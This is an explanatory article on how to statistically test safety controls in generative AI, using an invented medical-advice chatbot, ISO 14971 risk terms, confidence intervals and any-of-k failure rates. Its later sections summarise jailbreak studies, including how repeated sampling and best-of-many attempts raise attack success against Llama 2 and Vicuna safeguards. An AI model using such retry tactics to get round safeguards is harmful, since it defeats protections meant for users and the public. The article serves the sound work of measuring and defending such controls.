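# Statistical testing of safety controls in generative AI systems

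## What does it mean to test a risk control when the outputs vary?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or sound on request. Most of those that answer in words use a large language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next. Such a system composes each answer afresh, so it can give different answers to the same question. Safety engineers routinely check that a protective measure works before anyone relies on it, and this variation makes the check harder. One successful test shows only that the measure can work. To find out how often it fails, a tester needs a sample of test cases, a rule for judging each answer and a way to account for chance.

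Medicine is a good field for studying this problem because a wrong answer can injure someone and there are already settled rules for managing risk. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes general-purpose models as an important entry point to health information, with the public now using them to look into symptoms and find care.

In this invented example, a company offers a chatbot that gives medical advice based on the symptoms users describe. Its developers have added a safeguard that requires it to send users to emergency care when their symptoms suggest an emergency, such as crushing chest pain or sudden weakness down one side of the body. A test team assembles 500 test cases, each a scripted message or conversation from a user with emergency symptoms, and runs each case once. A case fails if the reply would leave the user in danger. Of the 500 replies, 490 pass,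 so the failure rate is 2%.

### Hazard, harm and risk control

The vocabulary for this kind of work comes from the International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), or ISO 14971. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. For the invented assistant, the hazard is falsely reassuring advice. The hazardous situation arises when somebody having a heart attack reads that advice. The harm is the death or lasting heart damage that may follow if they stay at home.

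The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) includes a sample chart with four levels of severity, from minor to fatal, though manufacturers may choose other levels. A pass rate doesn't measure severity. If one of the ten failed replies delays treatment for a broken wrist and another delays treatment for a stroke, each counts as one failure in 500.

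Van Vroonhoven also describes an optional way to split the probability of harm, P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 comes from someone with emergency symptoms, the assistant fails 2% of these people, and 1 in 10 of those failures leads to harm. Then 100,000 conversations would include 1,000 emergencies and result in 20 hazardous situations and 2 injuries, so P1 is 20 in 100,000 and P2 is 1 in 10. The 500-case test provides only the 2% failure rate. The share of emergencies must come from records of use, and the chance of injury from medical knowledge. An error in either estimate changes the result as much as an error in the test would.

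ISO 14971 uses "risk control" for the process of deciding on measures and putting them in place. Engineers also use the phrase for the measure itself, meaning anything intended to make a harm less likely or less severe. Van Vroonhoven lists the options in order of preference. The best is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible. An assistant that declined to discuss symptoms would come close, but it would lose most of its usefulness. Next come protective measures, such as a filter that scans each message for signs of an emergency and replaces the reply with a fixed instruction to call an ambulance. Information for the user, such as an on-screen warning, comes last. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk.

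### Was the control implemented, and does it reduce risk?

Van Vroonhoven explains that under ISO 14971, a manufacturer must verify both that each control is in place and that it is effective. These two checks require different evidence.

Inspection and ordinary software tests can mostly answer the first question, whether the control is in place. They can check whether the released version of the assistant includes the emergency instruction in the text the model receives with every conversation, and whether the filter runs in the phone app as well as on the website. The second question is what happens to users. The model can receive the instruction in every conversation and still give a soothing reply to a man who describes his heart attack as indigestion. Conversely, a team could see a run of good replies while a configuration error had left the filter off, because the model happened to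 give good advice in those cases without it.

This is why the 98% pass rate doesn't fully show whether the control is effective. It describes the assistant only with the control in place. If the same assistant would have passed 97% of the cases without the control, the control contributes very little. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating a theoretical risk for a device without a control that is a permanent part of its design. That seems right for judging the residual risk, since nobody will ever use the device without the control. But showing that the control *reduced* the risk requires measuring the assistant both with and without it.

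The standard also does not settle whether 98% is good enough. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. For a test, this means fixing an acceptance criterion, the result that the control must reach, before anyone has seen the results. A team that has already counted ten failures will be tempted to choose a threshold that allows them.

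### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of scores from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

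p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens. Take a point in a reply where only two words are possible, "call" with a probability of 90% and "rest" with 10%, at a temperature of 1. The odds are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, to 81 to 1, and the chance of "rest" drops to about 1.2%. It does not reach zero. And because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, a single unlucky draw near the start can turn the whole reply in a different direction.

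When outputs vary, each possible reply to a test case has some probability. The per-case failure probability is the chance that one run of the case fails, which is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that would leave the user in danger. A single run shows only whether the case passed or failed that time, not how likely it was to fail.

Answers still vary at a temperature of zero, even though the software skips the random draw and always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The way the hardware groups its sums depends on how many requests the server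 handles together, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Different groupings produce tiny differences in the scores, which can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. Thinking Machines rejects a common explanation, that the order varies because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, because the computations that produce a model's answers return identical results when an engineer repeats them on identical input.

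The company tested this by sending one prompt, a request to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With software modified to fix the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. The first split was harmless, since Queens is in New York City. The experiment counted differences in wording and did not measure how often such a split would change a medical reply from safe to dangerous.

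### One passed test, one settled input

Conventional software is easier to test because it usually gives the same output for the same input. If a hospital program calculates the right drug dose for a 70 kg patient today, it will do so tomorrow, so long as nobody changes the program or what it runs on. A tester still has to decide which weights to try, but has no reason to try 70 kg fifty times. Much of the earlier medical AI behaves in roughly this way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, drew the contrast with generative AI in a discussion paper for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). It said that people generally consider non-generative models reproducible, while developers may intend generative products to give variable outputs for the same input.

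A developer could try to make the assistant give the same output to the same input every time by running it at temperature zero on software that fixes the order of the sums. This would be slower. In the Thinking Machines trial, a batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Repeatable test results would help anyone looking for the cause of a failure, but they would do little to support the safety claim, because each result covers only one wording. The FDA paper points out that a slight change of phrasing can change a generative model's response, and that nobody can reasonably test every input such a model might meet. A perfectly repeatable assistant might always direct a user who writes "my chest feels tight" to emergency care and always tell a user who writes "there's a tightness in my chest"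 to lie down.

### Reading the 98%

Here, a 2% chance of failing on an emergency message means that, over a very large number of such messages, the assistant would fail on about 2 in every 100. The 500 runs are a sample from that larger number. Another sample of 500 might contain 7 failures or 14, even if the assistant had not changed.

Statisticians express the uncertainty in a measured failure rate with a confidence interval, a range around the observed result. For 10 failures in 500 runs, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1% to a little under 4% (the formulas are given under the question of how many cases a claim needs). The 95% describes how often the method works over repeated tests. If many teams ran tests like this one and each computed its interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The upper end matters most for safety, because the data behind this observed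 2% failure rate also fit a true rate nearly twice as high.

The calculation assumes independent trials, meaning the result of one run does not change the odds for another. Two fair coin tosses are independent, so the chance of two heads is ½ × ½ = ¼. Test cases often break this assumption. If the team wrote 50 of its 500 cases by rewording a single message about chest pain, the assistant may well get all 50 right or most of them wrong, so the 50 runs give much less information than 50 unrelated ones would. The interval above would then be too narrow.

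It also covers only chance variation in which cases the team picked and which replies the model produced. It doesn't cover grading errors. A person or another model judged 490 replies safe, and qualified people disagree about such judgments. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*, cite an automated checker of hospital summaries that matched the reference verdict on 93% of model-written sentences, while individual human readers agreed with one another on 85%. They also warn that any error in a model used as a grader carries over into the assessment of the model under test. With so few failures, a few grading mistakes matter a lot. If the graders had wrongly passed five dangerous replies, the failure rate in this sample would be 3%.

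The difference between the test and real use may be the largest of these uncertainties, and it is certainly the hardest to quantify. OpenAI's models score above 95% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, yet Garcia and colleagues report two studies in which good MedQA results did not carry over to more realistic clinical tasks. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Garcia and colleagues discuss a programming benchmark in which subtle changes to the problems cut performance by an average of 39% across 51 models. The invented assistant could likewise do worse in real use than in the test if its scripted users describe their symptoms more clearly than frightened people do. The product may also change after testing. The FDA paper notes that a manufacturer may have little control over the general-purpose model underneath its device, so the assistant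 in use in June may differ slightly from the one that passed in March.

### Representative and adversarial sets

The meaning of the 98% depends on where the 500 cases came from. If the team drew them at random from real emergency messages, or weighted them to match the mix expected in use, they form a representative set, and the failure rate estimates how often the assistant would fail such users. If the team wrote the cases to make the control fail, they form an adversarial set. For example, a user might bury the chest pain in a long complaint about work, or insist that it is only heartburn and forbid any mention of hospitals.

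The failure rate on an adversarial set depends on how hard the testers looked for failures, so a rate of 40% would not mean that the assistant fails 40% of the people who need it. The result would still be useful, because every failure shows a way the control can break, possibly one too rare to turn up among 500 ordinary messages. A 98% pass rate on a representative set gives little idea of how the control would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. Whether that matters depends on the hazard. Van Vroonhoven notes that risk management for medical devices often excludes sabotage, but not always, because a manufacturer can reasonably foresee an attack by hackers. The users of the advice assistant mostly want the control to work, but for a safeguard that keeps a model from helping someone build a weapon, the people who matter most are those trying to get past it.

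## What can a single pass rate hide?

Even if the 500 emergency cases match real use and the graders make no mistakes, two systems with pass rates of about 98% can fail in very different ways. In system A, every case has a 2% chance of failing on each run. In system B, ten of the 500 cases always fail and the other 490 never do. If a team runs each case once, system A produces about ten failures and system B produces exactly ten, so the team can't tell them apart by their pass rates.

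More runs can tell the two systems apart. If the team reruns only the ten cases that failed, system B fails all ten again. In system A, each case has only a 2% chance of failing again, and there is an 82% chance that all ten pass. The difference also matters for repairs. System B's developers can study the ten failed messages and may find that they all describe, say, a stroke in a young person. System A's developers have no such set to study, because their failures happened by chance and the next test would produce about ten different ones.

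### What repetition does to the two systems

If one run of a case fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p. As with the coin tosses, the chance that k independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

In system A, every case has p = 0.02, so the chance that a case fails at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. In system B, p is 1 for ten cases and 0 for the rest, so repeating the test doesn't change the result. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the cases in a test set gives the expected any-of-k failure rate, the share of cases that fail at least once in k runs. The all-of-k pass rate is the share that pass all k runs, or 100% minus the any-of-k failure rate.

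| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, one run per case | 98% | 98% |
| Any-of-10 failure rate | 18.3% | 2% |
| Any-of-100 failure rate | 86.7% | 2% |
| All-of-10 pass rate | 81.7% | 98% |
| All-of-100 pass rate | 13.3% | 98% |

These two systems are the extremes. An assistant with an average failure rate of 2% can have an any-of-10 rate anywhere from 2%, if 2% of cases always fail and the rest never do, to 18.3%, if every case is equally likely to fail. If 20 of 500 cases failed half the time and the rest never failed, the average would still be 2%, and the any-of-10 rate would be about 4%.

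The formula assumes that runs are independent and have the same p. Asking again in the same conversation breaks that assumption because the model's earlier answer is part of the input for the next one. Extrapolating from a few measured runs to thousands of attempts is even riskier, and is better discussed alongside what an adversarial test measures.

### Average, any-of-k or all-of-k?

The right measure depends on how many tries the people involved get, and on who picks among the answers.

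If thousands of different people each describe an emergency once, the average pass rate determines how many of them a system fails. Both systems would fail about 20 people in every 1,000. But the average can't show who those people are. In system B, they all send the same few kinds of message, and asking again would never help them.

The any-of-k failure rate suits situations where one failure among many runs is enough to cause harm. Someone seeking a model's help with a weapon can ask a hundred times and use the one answer that isn't a refusal. The rate can also apply to patients, such as a man with a heart condition who asks the assistant about the same warning sign once a week for a year, in a new conversation each time. With system A, he has a 65% chance of reading at least one falsely reassuring reply. A team worried about such users could set an all-of-k pass rate as its acceptance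 criterion, for example by requiring at least 99% of cases to pass all 50 runs.

Some evaluations credit a system with its best answer out of k attempts. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models reason about and modify laboratory procedures, reports best-of-k scores because a scientist can compare several candidate answers before acting on one. The choice of k changed the ranking, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 statistically tied at one attempt but Kimi K3 clearly ahead at ten. Best-of-k would be a poor measure for emergency advice, because a frightened person usually reads one reply and wouldn't know which of ten to trust.

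### The worst answer of sixteen

The best-known medical example of measuring repeated answers is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Doctors wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 marks each reply against them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32.

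OpenAI also computed a worst-at-k score. The tester runs each case k times, keeps the lowest score for each case and averages those scores across cases. When scores are pass or fail, this is the all-of-k pass rate. The news site TechRound reports that OpenAI asked each question 16 times and that the worst score could be a third lower than the average. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the same figure and adds that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking missing context. A drop of a third from o3's average would leave about 0.40.

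That drop is harder to interpret than the any-of-k rates above. HealthBench gives partial credit, so a low score may mean that a reply omitted useful detail, not that it was dangerous. The grader is itself a language model and may score the same reply differently a second time, so the lowest of 16 scores will sometimes reflect unlucky grading rather than a bad answer.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, ran 74 dental cases ten times each on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model's worst-at-k score, the lowest score in k runs, fell as k rose from 1 to 10. Some fall was to be expected, because extra runs can lower the minimum but can't raise it. The differences between tasks are more informative. Multiple-choice answers were the most stable, and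 conversations with a simulated patient deteriorated most. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer exchanges give a model more chances to skip a question or lose track of what the patient has told it. Some of the paper's authors work for Medlinker, which makes one of the models they tested.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with other models on an aggregate of health evaluations. It gives no worst-at-k figure, so readers can't tell whether the gap between the average answer and the worst one has narrowed since o3.

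### Emergencies mixed with routine questions

So far every test case has been an emergency. Suppose instead that the set covers everything users ask about, with 450 routine cases and 50 emergencies. The assistant passes all the routine cases but fails ten emergencies. Its pass rate is again 98%, but it misses 20% of the emergencies.

Making the test set more representative of real use would hide the problem further. If only 1 conversation in 100 involved an emergency, as in the earlier example, the same assistant would score 99.8% because easy cases would make up more of the set. A team that wants to measure how an assistant handles emergencies has to test enough of them and report those results separately.

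Real medical results vary this much between hazards. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 clinical questions and scored them from 0 to 1 on 30 criteria. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96 on avoiding advice that would discourage essential vaccinations, but 0.48 on accounting for a patient's severe allergies. Across the six models, performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. Medlinker staff also worked on this study, and their company's model ranked first, but the spread within o3's results doesn't depend on that ranking.

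*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) reports a larger spread. Each of its 7,010 test items came from a mistake in a medical conversation, and the experiment tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would repeat it. The models repeated 2.9% of the mistakes about lifestyle advice and 74.1% of those about patient safety and triage (sorting patients by urgency). An average over all the categories, about 48%, would hide this difference. These aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because every item began as a mistake.

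### Failures that differ in severity

Even when emergencies are counted separately, the count still combines failures of unequal severity, such as delayed care for a wrist injury and delayed care for a stroke in the earlier example. Scores with partial credit also let small faults offset serious ones.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models on 948 questions from real patient consultations. A model grader gave each answer 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 1 if it was correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Haiku averaged 54.4 and GPT-4o averaged 53.4, a difference within the margin of error. But 19.2% of Claude Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's. Claude Haiku's average was as high because it also gave more fully correct answers. GPT-5 averaged 65.0, but 11.3% of its answers were wrong, almost the same share as GPT-4o's. Nearly all of its gain over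 GPT-4o came from having more correct answers and fewer partly correct ones. GPT-5 is clearly the better choice for writing patient leaflets that a doctor will check, but the three averages are nearly useless to someone worried about wrong answers that nobody checks.

Weighting failures by severity helps, but a weighted average can still hide a dangerous failure. Ma and colleagues had a panel of experts weight their criteria from 1 to 5. Managing a blocked airway got a 5 and warning about drug interactions got a 4. In a weighted average, one mishandled airway lowers the score as much as five faults of weight 1, so a model can make up for it by being careful about trivial matters. They therefore mark each safety check as pass or fail and treat a zero as a "clinical veto" on that scenario, whatever else the model did well. But their overall score still includes these zeros in a weighted average,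 so a veto lowers it just as any other failure would. A separate acceptance criterion for each level of severity would prevent that trade-off. A testing team might accept a few failures that delay treatment for a sprain, but no failures in its test that could kill a patient.

### Rates that answer different questions

Comparing two controls, or the same control before and after a change, requires rates that estimate the same quantity. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. It might be the share of emergency messages in real use that would get a dangerous reply.

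In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) examine what goes wrong when testers skip this step. They study the attack success rate, the share of an attacker's goals judged to have been met in a test of a model's safeguards. They say such rates can be compared only if the tests target quantities that it makes sense to compare and each test measures its own target accurately. In their example, nobody would compare two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part, because a large sample only makes the wrong comparison more precise.

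They found this error in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of attacking the open model Llama 2. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31. Huang and colleagues judged one response per goal for the older method. For the new one, they collected 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring program choose the most promising. The 0.89 was therefore in effect a best-of-392 rate, close to the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. By the formula above, an attacker with only a 1% chance of meeting a goal on each attempt has a 98% chance of meeting it at least once in 392 attempts. Because the two methods were given such different numbers of attempts, the two figures can't show which is more effective.

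Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 in all but the highest-temperature settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make the model more vulnerable, but the replication mostly contradicts that conclusion for a single attempt.

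The explanation is that the model became less like system B and more like system A as the temperature rose. At low temperatures it complied often with certain requests and almost never with many others. At higher temperatures its chance of complying fell for many requests, but for more of the others it rose from almost zero to slightly above zero. The average hardly changed. Over 49 attempts, however, a small chance on many requests produces at least one success on far more requests than a large chance on a few.

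The number of attempts may account for much of the apparent strength of specialised attacks. In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times and achieved 83% of the goals. In an earlier study of the same requests, the best of 17 specialised methods achieved 88%, also with about 50 attempts. Different graders judged the two results, so the gap isn't exact, but a developer who saw only the 88% might credit the method with a result that repeating the unmodified requests could nearly match.

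Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for attack success rates calculated in different ways. Suppose there are two attack messages and 100 goals, and each message works for a different half of the goals. The rate is 100% if a goal counts as met when either message works, but 50% if the rate is that of the single best message. Papers have called both of these Top-1. They often left the definition ambiguous or omitted the calculation from their published code, and nobody can correct the figures afterwards without records of the individual runs.

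A single HealthBench score can also hide which averaging formula and which version of the test produced it. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scores 46.5 or 41.8 on the full benchmark, depending on the formula, and 90.9 on HealthBench Consensus, a variant with fewer criteria per conversation. The paper also traces a published HealthBench score of 88 to the Consensus variant. Most of the apparent improvement from o3's 0.60 to that 88 may therefore come from the change of test.

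Comparisons between hazards need similar caution. o3's low score on allergies might mean that the model handles allergies badly, or that Wang and colleagues wrote harder questions about allergies than about vaccinations. Chouldechova and colleagues raise this objection to rankings of risk areas in general. They say such a comparison is reasonable if the test cases for each area reflect what users send.

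### Rankings that change, and one that didn't

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that changing the test procedure can reverse a ranking. They compared two methods of producing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, on 50 harmful requests to the open model Vicuna. Under the original procedures, the first method succeeded on 64% of the requests and the second on 32%. When they limited each method to five candidate responses per request, the first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The limit also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could make, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fewer searches and fewer responses. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment or claim statistical significance, though a swing from 32 points ahead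 to 50 points behind is large for 50 requests.

They also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, their strictest grader found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The any-of-100 rate also hides how the chance of success varies between requests. It would be 50% if every request had a 0.7% chance of success on each run, or if half the requests had a much higher chance and half had none. Distinguishing these cases requires the results for each request.

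An attack can also appear to succeed less consistently than its headline rate suggests because the grader is inconsistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, counted an attack as successful only if ten evaluations in a row agreed. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with one evaluation. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, so the lower all-of-k rates came from inconsistency in the grader, not in the control. The stricter count also left the attacks in the same order.

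### The case for a single number, and what it needs beside it

The stable order that Monteuuis and colleagues found gives some support to simple scores. They conclude that rankings of attacks are reliable however many evaluations a tester requires, though absolute rates are not. If a hospital only wants to know which of four products is best, a crude score may be good enough.

A single number is also easier to audit, because an outsider can rerun the test and check whether the result matches. TechRound describes HealthBench's appeal as a single score that any lab can reproduce. Fixing one figure in advance also leaves a developer little room to choose what to advertise, whereas a developer with twenty rates can advertise the best one. Twenty rates from small groups of cases will also include a few that look alarming by chance.

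These are good reasons to choose a main measure before the test and stick to it, but not to publish it alone. An auditor can confirm that a pass rate of 98% is reproducible without learning that the assistant misses a fifth of emergencies. The reversal that Nguyen and colleagues observed also shows that a ranking can depend on the number and arrangement of attempts, so readers need to know the test procedure before they can rely on the ranking.

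A reader needs to know at least what real-world rate the figure is meant to estimate, where the cases came from, how many there were, how many times the team ran each one and how it combined the runs. The reader also needs to know the system's settings and who or what did the grading. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend showing how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts, which would make the difference between systems A and B clear. If the figure is a change, the reader needs the starting level too. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. That could be a fall from 10% to about 3% or from 0.1% to about 0.03%.

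For the invented assistant, the additions could fit in a short paragraph. Suppose the team runs 450 routine cases and 50 emergencies ten times each, and 98% of the 5,000 runs pass. The team would add that all 100 failures were in emergencies, where 20% of runs failed. Eight emergency cases failed every time and four failed in half of their runs, so 24% of emergency cases failed at least once in ten runs (the any-of-10 failure rate). The team would also list those twelve cases with the harm each could cause, and keep the record of every run so that others could recalculate the rates.

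## How many test cases, and how many runs of each, does a claim need?

The simplest design is the one in the original example, with 500 unrelated emergency cases and one run of each. Drawing a case at random and running it once is like tossing a coin that lands on "fail" with the system's average failure rate, p. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly x failures in n runs is

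P(x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n runs fail. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% fails 10 of 500 cases on average, but only about one test in eight would give exactly 10 failures. More than 95% of tests would give between 4 and 16.

### From a count to an interval

The team has the opposite problem, because it knows the number of failures and wants the failure rate. To find the upper end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, it raises the assumed rate p until ten or fewer failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests. To find the lower end, it lowers p until ten or more would occur in only 2.5%. For 10 failures in 500 runs, the interval is 1.0% to 3.6%.

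The Wilson interval uses the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If the true rate is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval contains every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate p̂. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 10 failures in 500 runs, the Wilson interval is 1.1% to 3.6%. For the assistant that failed 10 of 50 emergencies and passed every routine question, the interval for emergencies is 11% to 33%. With an interval that wide, a team would know it has a serious problem but could hardly tell whether next month's version is better.

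### Why the textbook formula fails near zero

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The formula calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate, p̂, so the interval narrows as p̂ approaches zero and has zero width when there are no failures.

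| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 500 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| 10 failures in 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% | 10.0% to 33.7% |
| 1 failure in 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 0 failures in 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of systems with true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions per test, the "95%" normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

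That average includes many middling rates, for which the formula works well. It works much worse for rates close to zero, which safety controls should have. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of finding no failures, in which case the interval has zero width and excludes the true rate. Across all possible results, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

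### When nothing fails

The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of passing n independent cases in a row, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If all 500 emergency cases had passed, the exact bound would be 0.597% and the rule of three would give 0.6%.

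Turning the formula round gives the number of cases a claim needs.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,440 |

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate takes about ten times as many test cases. A claim of one failure in a million would take about three million cases. The difficulty of running that many is a general limit of testing.

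The last column is calculated the same way, except that the chance of exactly one failure is added to the chance of none. Both designs give a system with a 1% failure rate at most a 5% chance of passing, but allowing one failure, with more cases, makes a good system more likely to pass. An assistant that fails only once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 and so missing the target. With 473 cases and one failure allowed, its chance of missing the target falls to 8%.

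Before testing, the team has to choose how many failures to allow. If it planned for 299 cases with no failures, saw one failure and then extended the test to 473 cases, a system with a 1% failure rate would have a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one.

Chen, Lu and Simonetti of the FDA describe the usual acceptance criterion for a diagnostic device in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023). The developer sets a performance goal in advance, then compares a confidence limit with it. Under such a rule, an observed failure rate of 2% in 500 cases would not meet a goal of at most 3%, because the upper confidence limit is above 3%.

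The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more cases the team needs. To have an 80% chance of showing that an assistant's rate is under 3%, the team needs about 300 cases if the true rate is 1% and about 1,600 if it is 2%. *What FDA Reviewers Will Ask About Your Sensitivity/Specificity Sample Size* (Shrestha and Dahal, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical example. If a device detects 90% of diseased patients, a study with 30 such patients has only an 18% chance of showing that the device detects at least 80%.

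Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. But Clopper-Pearson is safer for claims based on zero failures. The one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound for 500 cases with no failures is 0.54%, yet a system with that failure rate would pass all 500 cases 6.7% of the time. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), keeps that chance at 5%.

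### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 95

The table gives the number of cases, not runs. Running 15 cases 20 times each would produce 300 outputs, but it wouldn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Repeated runs of one case are independent in a narrow sense, because the model draws each answer afresh, but they all share that case's failure probability. If the assistant always misses strokes in young people, 20 runs of such a case will produce 20 failures, and the team will learn about only one kind of message.

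The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, separates these two sources of uncertainty. If the average failure rate is μ and each result counts as 0 or 1, the variance of one run of a randomly chosen case is

μ(1 − μ) = B + W

B, the between-case variance, measures how much the failure probability differs from case to case. W, the within-case variance, measures how much the result changes when a tester repeats a case, and equals the average of p(1 − p) over the cases. In the previous section, system A had only within-case variance, while system B had only between-case variance because each of its cases either always failed or never did.

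Real results also differ in this way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates the variation in language models' benchmark results between questions from the variation between repeats of the same question. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less than those on the logic problems when a model repeated a question, but more from one question to another.

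With n cases and m runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

B/n + W/(nm)

More runs reduce only the second term. To see what this costs, let r = B/(B + W), the correlation between two runs of the same case. The variance is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for nm independent runs. This multiplier is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size:

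nm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Suppose 4% of an assistant's test cases fail half the time and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 2%, and r, the correlation between runs of the same case, is about 0.5. If a team runs 50 cases 20 times each, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 outputs give about as much information as 95 independent outputs. More reruns of the same 50 cases could not raise this above n/r = 50/0.5 = 100. Running 1,000 different cases once each would give 1,000 independent outputs.

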